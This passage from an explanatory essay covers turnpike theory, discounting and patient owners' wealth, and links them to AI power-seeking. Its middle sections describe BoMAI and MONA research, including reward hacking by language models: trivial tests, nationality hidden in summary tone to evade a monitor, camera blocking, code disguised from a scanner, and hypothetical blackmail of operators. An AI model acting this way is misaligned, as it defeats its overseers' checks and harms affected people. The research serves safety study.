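The owner's goal affects the bound only logarithmically, through s. If the balanced mix serves another goal a hundred times less well, so that s is a thousandth of V, the bound rises from 44 periods to 134. So even owners whose goals the fastest-growing goods serve poorly will follow the same path for most of a long horizon. But if the balanced stock contains none of what the owner wants, s is zero and the formula gives no bound.

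This last case arises in the example with machines, because the fastest-growing stock contains no cattle. But the proof still works if the comparison plan converts the machines in the last period and so misses one doubling. If every good has a price of 1, growing cattle achieves 55% of the best growth factor and conversion achieves 50%. The bound is then ln 2 / ln(1/0.55), or about 1.16, so an owner can stop doubling machines for at most one period, which is needed for the conversion.

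Radner's theorem limits how many periods the owner spends off the turnpike, but doesn't determine when those periods occur. Later "very strong" versions also restrict when they occur. Panek proved one for an economy whose technology changes with the size of investment and converges to a limit. In that economy, once the best plan reaches the turnpike, it stays there, except possibly in the last period.

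### Radner's two restrictive conditions

Radner named two conditions as the most restrictive in this kind of model. The first is that the owner's preferences over final stocks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying a stock by some factor multiplies its score by a power of that factor. With the score used above, doubling the stock doubles the score. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips doesn't meet this condition. It might still build machines first, but if several routes would guarantee its paperclips, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to choose the fastest.

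The second condition is that the balanced path is the only direction of growth that maximises profit at von Neumann's prices. Without it, the fixed loss in step 2 disappears. Suppose an economy has only steel and grain, and each period a unit of steel yields eight units of grain while a unit of grain yields half a unit of steel. The balanced path has four units of grain for each unit of steel, and both double every period. But an owner who starts with one unit of each has half a unit of steel and eight of grain after one period, and four of each after two. The ratio of grain to steel alternates between 1 and 16 forever instead of approaching 4. If steel costs four times as much as grain, the value of the stock still doubles every period, so the owner loses no value by being off the balanced path.

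Lionel McKenzie handled such cases by considering the whole set of processes that lose nothing, which he called the von Neumann facet. The best long plans stay close to this set most of the time, though they may move around within it. Accumulation is then goal-neutral only in a weaker sense, because owners with different goals choose from the same set of processes but may hold different stocks at the same time.

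### Owners who consume along the way

Radner's owner gets nothing until the last day, whereas Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, studied plans that maximise the welfare from consumption during a finite planning period. He also found a turnpike, the "modified golden rule". If the owner discounts the future, this capital stock is smaller than the one that sustains the most consumption.

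For example, suppose that in the earlier economy, where a stock of x yields 10√x next period, the owner values consumption by its logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date, the best plan saves 45% of output every period. A stock of 1 grows to 4.5 after one period, 13.9 after three and 18.4 after five. A stock of 100 falls to 21.3 after five periods, so the stock approaches 20.25 from both starting points.

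An end date makes little difference until it is close. The same owner saves about 43% of output when three more periods remain, 39% when two remain, 31% when one remains and nothing in the last period. *Optimal Growth*, an online guide to these models, describes how a more distant end date generally brings the best path closer to the one with no end date.

This is the same stock as in the earlier example, where the owner's value was linear in consumption. How quickly extra consumption loses value for the owner affects only how fast the owner approaches it. An owner with a discount factor of 0.5 approaches a stock of 6.25 just as steadily. So in an economy with one good and diminishing returns, impatience moves the turnpike but does not remove it.

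With many goods, the turnpike depends on what the owner likes to consume. Someone who drinks wine every evening has to keep vineyards throughout, and someone who heats a house with wood has to keep a forest. The theorems still imply that one owner's plans converge from different starting stocks, but not that owners with different tastes gather the same things. Radner's version gives stronger support to the claim that the final goal barely changes the path, because its owners put off all consumption until the end.

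### Why discounting calls for a factor near one

Discounting also weakens the proof. Without discounting, an owner who stays off the turnpike loses at least some fixed amount every period, and the total eventually exceeds any one-time sacrifice needed to get onto it. With a discount factor of β, losing one unit every period forever adds up to only 1/(1 − β) units. If getting onto the turnpike requires giving up 15 units, an owner with β = 0.9 would rather stay off and lose 10, while an owner with β = 0.95 would give up 15 to avoid losing 20. The threshold in this example is about β = 0.933, and it would be lower if getting onto the turnpike required a smaller sacrifice.

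In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) did not discount the future and compared plans by whether one eventually falls behind another. He let the technology and the owner's preferences change over time but assumed no uncertainty, and his proofs didn't require a balanced path to exist. In this setting, the best plans approach one another rather than a fixed mix of goods.

The first general results with discounting and many goods came in 1976. Scheinkman (1976), in *On optimal steady states of n-sector growth models when utility is discounted*, assumed smooth functions, a discount factor close enough to 1 and a strictly convex technology, which means roughly that the average of two different plans always yields more than the average of their results. He first proved that the best path must come close to a stationary stock at least once, a stock that the owner would choose to keep unchanged. He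 then proved that a path that comes close enough stays close and converges to that stock. David Cass and Karl Shell published a similar theorem in the same year.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the economy, and McKenzie later made the relationship more precise in *Turnpike Theory, Discounted Utility, and the von Neumann Facet* (1983). He relied on these conditions:

- The owner can discard goods freely, and utility is concave in the stocks at the start and end of each period, which rules out increasing returns.
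- Limited inputs give limited outputs, and a large enough stock shrinks whatever the owner does.
- From some stock, the economy can produce more than 1/β times as much of every good in one period. This is the βG condition for many goods at once.
- The owner starts with enough goods to reach, in a finite time, a stock from which every good can grow.
- The facet has only one set of supporting prices, and being a given distance away from it costs at least a fixed amount, which is the same for all the discount factors considered.

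Under these conditions, the best path eventually stays within some distance of the facet, though it may still cycle or move chaotically within that distance. The distance shrinks as the owner becomes more patient, and it can be as small as one likes if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Some economies have a turnpike at any discount factor. This happens, for example, when only one stationary stock is optimal and the owner's utility each period is the sum of two parts, one depending on the current stock and the other on how much the owner adds to it. So a factor near 1, though sufficient under McKenzie's conditions, is not always necessary.

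In other economies, the result also depends on the starting stock. If returns increase with scale at first and diminish later, a very patient owner builds up a large stock and a very impatient one runs it down to nothing. At intermediate levels of patience, owners who start above a critical stock accumulate and those who start below it run their stock down, even if they have the same discount factor and goal.

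### Heavy discounting and arbitrary paths

Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, study policy functions, the rules that give next period's stock for any current stock. They take any such rule that is twice continuously differentiable and keeps the stock within a bounded range, and prove that for every discount factor below some positive limit, there is a growth problem for which the rule is the best plan. The problems they construct have ordinary features, such as diminishing returns and an owner who prefers having more at the start of a period. The limit depends on the rule, and they show how to calculate a bound for it.

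One such rule sets next period's stock at 4x(1 − x), where x is the current stock as a fraction of its maximum. An owner who starts at 0.200 has 0.64 after one period and 0.92 after two. An owner who starts at 0.201 has nearly the same stock for the first few periods, but after ten periods the first owner has about 0.15 and the second about 0.99. In some economies, this erratic path is the best possible plan for a sufficiently impatient owner.

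Boldrin and Montrucchio build an economy to fit each rule, so their result doesn't show that impatient owners generally behave this way. The impatient owner in the one-good example above, for instance, moves steadily towards a stock of 6.25. The construction also combines the technology and the owner's tastes in a single utility function, so it doesn't show that differences in taste alone would produce all these patterns among owners who share the same technology. Still, it proves that general assumptions about growth can't guarantee a common path once the discount factor is low enough.

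### Known technology, no rivals and late conversion

In all these models, the owner knows which processes will be available. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, studied how much of the theory still holds when these processes change over time. Under suitable conditions, the prices associated with different efficient paths converge, so there is still something like a common path, though it changes with the technology. But the theorems don't cover owners who disagree about which process is fastest, and two such owners may invest in quite different things even if both are patient and have the same goal.

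Risk can also lead owners with different goals to follow different plans. Suppose each period brings a 10% chance that all the machines break down for good, while cattle, timber and salmon are safe. An owner who wants the most salmon on average should still double the machines for nine periods, with about a 39% chance of reaching 51,200. An owner who needs 200 cattle and has no use for more should convert in the first period and be sure of 236. Without the risk, both could have followed the same plan.

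The models also have a single planner, or owners who don't get in one another's way. Suppose the three owners share a plant that can convert only 51,200 machines per period. If they all wait until the tenth period and share the plant equally, each gets about 17,000 units of what they want. An owner who converts alone in the ninth period gets 28,160, so each has a reason to leave the turnpike early. The theorems also leave out theft and spending on guards, and they don't determine who ends up with the stock when owners differ in patience.

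Whether the argument covers different goals depends most on the assumption that owners can convert goods late. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on it too. Conversion can be slow if the horizon is long enough. An owner who wants whisky that takes 12 periods to mature can spend 88 periods of a 100-period horizon doubling machines, but with a horizon of 12 must start distilling at once. Late conversion doesn't work for some goals, however long the horizon. An owner who wants a particular old forest to be standing at the end must protect it in every period, because no number of machines can replace it.

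## Proposals to keep AI short-sighted so that it does not gather power

If an agent accumulates resources only when later outcomes matter enough to it, designers could try to build AI that gives no weight to outcomes beyond some horizon. Such an AI would have no reason to gather money or influence for use after that horizon. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) present such a design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and describe it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

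A short horizon isn't enough by itself. An agent that cares only about the next hour would still rob a bank if it could do so in ten minutes and spend the money in the remaining fifty. So designers also have to ensure that gaining power cannot benefit the agent before the horizon ends.

### A boxed agent whose rewards end with the episode

A reinforcement learning agent tries to get as much reward as it can, whatever task the reward is meant to encourage. Cohen and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable agent would take control of the source of its reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere. Their alternative, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator opens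 the door early, the episode ends and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

BoMAI chooses actions to maximise its total reward in the current episode, weighting every step equally and ignoring later episodes, so it has a fixed end date. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received every reward it cares about. Persuading the operator to put a fortune into an account for it would therefore be worth nothing to BoMAI, whereas an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no end date would still find the plan attractive.

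BoMAI may still seek power inside the room. If 20 steps remain and it expects a reward of 0.9 at each, it would lose 18 in expected reward if the operator left, so it has a reason to keep the operator there until time runs out.

The argument so far assumes that BoMAI understands its own situation, but BoMAI has to learn how the world works. It starts with a very large set of world-models, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. It updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from such an episode.

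Cohen and colleagues assume that the candidates BoMAI considers include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They call this human-level intelligence, because it holds for any task the operator chooses to reward.

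The safety result needs a second assumption, because different world-models can fit the same evidence. One model might define the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the stored number.

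To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside while the door is shut. If each extra bit of memory halves a model's initial probability, a model that needs 100 extra bits starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable than one that doesn't. The second assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

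Given both assumptions, and a computer that nobody has tampered with, they prove that BoMAI will probably stop having outside ambitions. More exactly, from some episode onwards, BoMAI will probably always plan with a model in which its effects on the outside world make no difference to its current rewards. Designers can bring the probability of this as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough.

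The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, for which there is little evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it falls far short of establishing the specific claim about rooms and outside worlds.

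The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody can test this by running BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Its designers hope that practical systems can use the design later.

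The box is worth building only if what BoMAI writes is useful outside it. Operators might, for example, ask for a proposal for cancer research. BoMAI then has a reason to make the proposal convincing, but a reason to make it correct only to the extent that the operators can tell whether it is. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best case against the proposal, so that the operators become better judges. They regard this kind of deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because the agent isn't trying to gain power from it. That seems fair, but a faulty proposal can kill people even if the agent isn't seeking power.

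They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an operator who does nothing also makes no use of BoMAI's answers, so the safeguard makes the system useless in those episodes.

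### Replacing later reward with approval

BoMAI's operator has to judge during the episode whether a proposal will work later, so the foresight comes from a person. Paul Christiano had proposed something similar in 2014, called approval-directed agents, which choose actions that an overseer would approve of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) mention his proposal as having a similar target to their own. They turn the idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which does not need a sealed room.

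MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve little separately. Gathering resources in order to misuse them later fits this description, because the gathering benefits the agent only through the misuse.

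Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards, discounted by γ, back to earlier actions, so training strengthens an early action if it led to a large reward much later. Under MONA, an action at step i gets credit only for

rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward at that step and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the agent works through the whole task, the training program cuts the record into single steps, and it adds the approval to each step's reward. It then makes each action more or less likely according to that step's total alone.

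Suppose an agent can start a two-step task with one of two actions. One brings 0.2 in reward and approval combined, and sets up a trick that brings 1 in the second step. The other brings 0.5 and leads to honest work that brings 0.4. Without discounting, ordinary training credits these actions with 1.2 and 0.9, so the agent learns the trick. MONA credits them with only 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent learns the honest start.

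Farquhar and colleagues prove, for an idealised diagram of MONA and ordinary training, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the current step but not of later steps. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control them at every step. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so the method does nothing to prevent flattery, for example.

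### Experiments with MONA

Two of the three test environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward affected what the model learned about the first.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The first model was already too good at such problems for training to make a visible difference, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected learning in subtle ways.

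After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method produced a model that wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100%. Since a correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

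The ordinary method produced a model that scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, and so due for acceptance, the summary described her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described her as having very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had almost no effect on its decisions.

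The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect two rewards of 1. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and an episode has at most 50 steps, so an agent that counts the whole episode gains from blocking the camera even if the detour is very long. Of the three hacks, this one looks most like an investment, because the agent gives up a little reward early to collect more later.

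The simplest version of this experiment had no neural network, and the researchers could set exactly how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent started to do it only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the worst plan takes can't use this result to choose a safe horizon, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

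They also trained neural networks in this grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, reports the final figures from the data they released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath reran the version without a neural network, but these percentages only confirm what the original team recorded and do not independently replicate the training.

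In another experiment, the original team started with a network that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the hacking. Without this result, MONA might have seemed to work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

The researchers also planned an environment in which two agents bid in auctions. They expected ordinary training to lead the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents settled into competitive bidding under both training methods. The published evidence therefore consists of three small environments that the researchers built to contain a known hack. None of them lets an agent accumulate money or influence over a long period.

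### Whether foresight returns through the overseer

The main objection to these designs is that they only move the patience from the agent to its overseer. If the overseer's approval accurately reflects consequences in the distant future, the agent will act as a patient agent would. Otherwise, the agent may be safe only because it can't do much.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the first half of this objection precise. If the approval for each action equals the future reward that an optimal agent would earn after it, MONA produces an optimal policy for the whole task. In the earlier example, an agent could stay in a nearby room worth 0.5 per period or walk ten periods further to a room worth 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, it would stay. But if an overseer with a factor of 0.99 rates each step, the farther room is worth about 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.81, compared with 0.5 for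 the nearer one, so the overseer approves of walking. The agent then makes the whole journey even though it cares only about the next step.

If the overseer approves of saving money, a MONA agent will do so and may gather resources as effectively as a patient owner would. An AI with a short optimisation horizon may therefore still accumulate resources.

Defenders of MONA reply that the foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make a profit that discovers it can send ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. Under ordinary training, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit rewards this. Under MONA, compressing the code gets no extra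 approval, even if the overseer never anticipated the trick, because the overseer has no reason to think that it helps.

This works only if approval doesn't depend on what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues order six ways of arriving at it, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help them do it.
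2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the result.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, and the overseer passes the final reward back.

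The last is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Even the third has a weakness, because traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that nobody wanted the agent to get it that way.

They tested something close to the fourth option in the loan task. A copy of the model that training no longer changed made the loan decision from each summary, and its result served as approval. The tone of the summaries came to reveal nationality again, and the copy's decisions followed nationality. The agent had no stake in its own later decision but had learned to steer another decision-maker. In the same way, an AI could steer a person who finishes a task on its behalf.

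Overseers may let outcomes back into the ratings without intending to, because waiting to see how an action turned out usually makes its rating more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues accept less accurate ratings as one drawback of their method. Their method does let overseers use a prediction market or a whole research project to predict the results of a single action and rate it during training, even if this would take far too long while the agent is working.

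Richard Ngo raised a different objection to myopic training in 2020, which Farquhar and colleagues summarise as the risk that a model learns to optimise within its own context. They agree that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that already has a "character" with long-range aims might still pursue a hack that training never encouraged. Whether training on short horizons produces a system with a short horizon is a separate empirical question.

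### What short horizons cost

The second half of the objection, that an agent without foresight is not useful, is partly true by definition, because an agent that optimises one step at a time will generally earn less measured reward than one that optimises the whole task. In the loan task the lower reward was intended, because everything above 0.4 came from using nationality. In the programming task the MONA model did the real job better despite its lower measured reward. But where the measured reward is exactly right, an agent that earns less of it is less useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who also thought it a blunder would not have approved it, so MONA would probably never have taught the move.

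A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for each action reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, and better wherever the best next action improves on the expert's usual one. Perfect imitation would only match the expert's performance. This result is a theorem that assumes perfect optimisation and an exact estimate of how well the expert would do.

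With imperfect estimates, the agent may need a longer horizon to do anything useful. In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval succeeded at the task only when they optimised more than one step ahead. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without hacking at some horizons, but the range was narrower. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

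Heath tested how well an agent performs when a learned substitute replaces perfect approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

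Most of that gap may be unrelated to short horizons. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most configurations only once, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is mainly a reason to doubt safety figures for weak agents, because zero hacking at 11.9% competence is much weaker evidence of safety than zero hacking at 99.9%.

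Designers can also trade safety for ability by making each step longer. MONA protects only against plans that span several steps, so each step must be too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. In the programming task, for example, the model could have hacked in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A weak agent might safely be given long steps. For a strongly superhuman agent, Farquhar and colleagues think the steps could have to be very short, and they don't know how short.

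A designer could instead keep the steps short and let the agent optimise several of them together. A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack. Thornley describes a similar trade-off, in which a more useful agent is also more willing to tamper with a shutdown button. But a longer horizon can also make an agent perform worse. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimises one step earns a total of 91, while an agent that optimises two steps earns −91 because it pursues a medium-term gain that leads to a long-term loss.

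The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and advises more monitoring for them instead. It suggests that developers may need MONA once systems find strategies that people can't evaluate, or earlier where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable.

### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

Michael Cohen, BoMAI's lead author, later argued that the law should prevent far-sighted AI from being built. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, single out reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than humans. They argue that if people tell such an agent to maximise its reward and might at some point withhold it, the agent has a strong incentive to take control away from people. They extend the argument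 to other "long-term planning agents", whatever method produced them.

They propose that regulators forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They favour a ban, which seems drastic compared with the usual practice of testing a product before release, because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes the dilemma that testers may have to give a system the chance to bypass human control to find out whether it would. If the chance is fake, a capable agent might recognise this and behave well.

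The proposed ban covers agents that combine a long horizon with great ability, and the argument for it depends on both. A patient but incompetent agent can't remove people's control over it. A very capable agent that gives no weight to anything after the current step has no reason to secure its future reward. A regulator who accepted the argument might therefore want to exempt agents trained with MONA. But the theorem about perfect approval explains why a MONA agent with a far-sighted overseer can behave just like a long-term planner. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on watching the system work and would have to examine how developers trained it, including how they constructed the approval.

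A later paper, *Position* (2025), argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these more easily, and wouldn't have to establish how far ahead an agent cares. But a rule based on the length of the sequence would cover a harmless agent that files invoices all year and miss one that can take over a server in three commands.

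## The argument that the most patient owners end up with everything

An impatient agent has less reason to gather power, but it may lose out to patient rivals. Economists have argued since the 1920s that when owners discount the future at different rates, the most patient one gradually comes to hold all the wealth, while the others live on wages or have nothing. The patient owner can do this just by saving for long enough, without stealing or cheating.

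### Ramsey's two classes

On the last page of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey considers families that go on forever, each with its own constant discount rate. Every family needs a minimum income to survive and gains nothing from income above a higher level, which he calls bliss.

If this economy has stopped changing, no family's spending is still rising or falling. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate must therefore have reached bliss, since until then it saves and its spending rises. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate must be at the minimum, since until then its spending falls. Ramsey concludes that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

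The conjecture depends on families that never end. Ramsey also describes people who care nothing for their heirs, start work with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. The patient ones save when they are young and the impatient ones may borrow, but every generation starts again from zero, so no fortune can outgrow the rest. The conjecture therefore applies to dynasties and to other owners that outlast a human life, such as foundations.

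Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which nobody can borrow. This economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wages. At about the same time, Truman Bewley studied an economy with unrestricted borrowing. There, the impatient households pledge their future wages to lenders, and after a finite time they consume nothing.

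The interest rate settles at the most patient household's discount rate because that household is the last one still willing to save. Suppose its discount rate is 3% and everyone else's is 5%. If capital earns 6%, all of them want to save. The stock of machines grows while the number of workers stays the same, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before and the return falls. Once the return drops below 5%, the impatient households start to spend their capital, but the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. If the return fell any further, the patient household would also spend capital, machines would become scarcer and the return would rise again. At 3% the patient household keeps what it has, while the others continue to spend their capital until it is gone.

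Suppose there are 100 such households with one worker each. A capital stock of K produces 10√K a year, half of which goes to wages, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The return after wear is 3% when the stock is about 3,906. Each household then earns a wage of about 3.1 a year. The patient household also receives about 117 from its capital, so it consumes about 38 times as much as any other household.

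The neighbours own none of the wealth however patient the household is, but they earn more when it is more patient. If its discount rate were 2% instead of 3%, it would build up a stock of about 5,102, and wages would be 14% higher.

Small differences in patience lead to the same result as large ones, but more slowly. Suppose a newcomer joins this economy with 39 units of capital, 1% of the total, and gains the same amount of value from each doubling of consumption. The newcomer runs out of capital in about 36 years with a discount rate of 5%, and in about 350 years with a rate of 3.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the patient household's. Ramsey warned that an economy might take centuries to settle in the simpler case where everyone discounts equally.

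Ramsey and Becker described the economy's resting state but did not prove that the economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it does in a model where time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's. From any starting distribution of capital, the most patient household owns all of it after some finite date. Wages, returns and consumption converge to their values in Becker's resting state.

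The first step is to show that an impatient household must run out of capital again and again. Suppose that such a household has no capital and begins to save at some late date, when wages and returns have almost stopped changing. It must then be consuming less than its wage. Because it is impatient, it wants its consumption to fall over time, so it will keep consuming less than its wage and its capital will never return to zero. This contradicts the first step, so after some date no impatient household starts saving.

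The result can fail when the model divides time into separate periods. Bouché and Pakhnin argue in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that it can also fail when the population grows.

### A saving rule for steady growth

In Becker's economy, the return on saving falls until only one household wants to save. If the return stays the same however much anyone saves, all owners may grow richer, and their shares depend on how fast each one's wealth grows.

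In *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Attanasio uses modern notation to restate Ramsey's condition for the best plan. The value of one more unit of consumption must fall at the rate r − ρ, where r is the return and ρ the discount rate, because a unit saved for a year grows by r but is discounted by ρ. If the value fell more slowly, the owner would do better to consume less now and more later, and if it fell faster, to consume more now.

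How fast that value falls also depends on σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about σ%. With σ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of another unit, and with σ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra unit therefore falls at the rate σg. Setting σg equal to r − ρ gives

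g = (r − ρ)/σ

An owner who lives entirely off wealth that earns a constant return consumes a constant fraction of it each year, so their wealth grows at the same rate g as their consumption. That fraction is the return minus the growth rate, r − (r − ρ)/σ. When σ = 1 it equals ρ, so an owner with a discount rate of 5% consumes 5% of their wealth every year, whatever the return. Ramsey had derived an equivalent rule for σ above 1.

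If two owners start with equal wealth and both have σ = 1, but one has a discount rate of 1% and the other 5%, the patient owner's wealth grows four percentage points a year faster. The impatient owner holds about 40% of their combined wealth after 10 years, about 12% after 50 years and 1.8% after 100 years.

The two growth rates differ by (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/σ, which does not depend on r. The gap is therefore the same in a stagnant economy as in a booming one, although the amounts of wealth are very different. The table shows what each unit of starting wealth becomes after 100 years.

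| Yearly return | Patient owner (ρ = 1%) | Impatient owner (ρ = 5%) | Impatient owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| 6% | 148 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 8,103 | 148 | 1.8% |

At a return of 10%, the impatient owner has become 148 times richer but still holds less than a fiftieth of the total. This is a loss if the owner wants something that depends on their share, such as winning a bidding war or an election, but not if they want something that depends only on the amount, such as a comfortable house.

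The return cancels only if both owners have the same σ. If the patient owner's σ is 3 instead of 1, their wealth grows at (r − 1%)/3, while the impatient owner's still grows at r − 5%. The two rates are equal when r is 7%. Above that, the impatient owner's share of total wealth grows, because the patient owner expects to be rich and sees little point in becoming even richer. So a low discount rate doesn't guarantee a high saving rate, and in a very fast-growing economy the difference in σ may matter more than the difference in patience.

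### Selection for patience

If patient owners keep gaining a larger share of wealth, they will eventually make most of the decisions in a market, whatever mix of owners it started with. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this kind of selection in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) by directly comparing rules for saving and investing. In a later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they stress that the process is economic rather than biological. Trading moves wealth towards people who use a successful rule, so nobody has to inherit or imitate it.

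In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), the economist Robin Hanson summarised the 1992 findings as showing that selection of this kind favours investors who discount the future as little as possible, value wealth logarithmically (σ = 1), and hold the beliefs closest to the truth.

Enough patience can outweigh bad judgement. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility bet against each other on a fair coin. One saves 99% of her wealth each period and thinks heads has a 60% chance. The other saves 95% and knows the coin is fair. Each divides her savings between heads and tails in proportion to the chances she gives them. Relative to her rival, the patient investor loses about 2% a period through her error and gains about 4% through her saving, so in the long run she ends up with nearly all the wealth. Her rival would win only if the patient investor put the chance of heads above about 64% or below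 about 36%. In *Evolution of Impatience*, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) call it a problem that selection favours the patient even over the smart.

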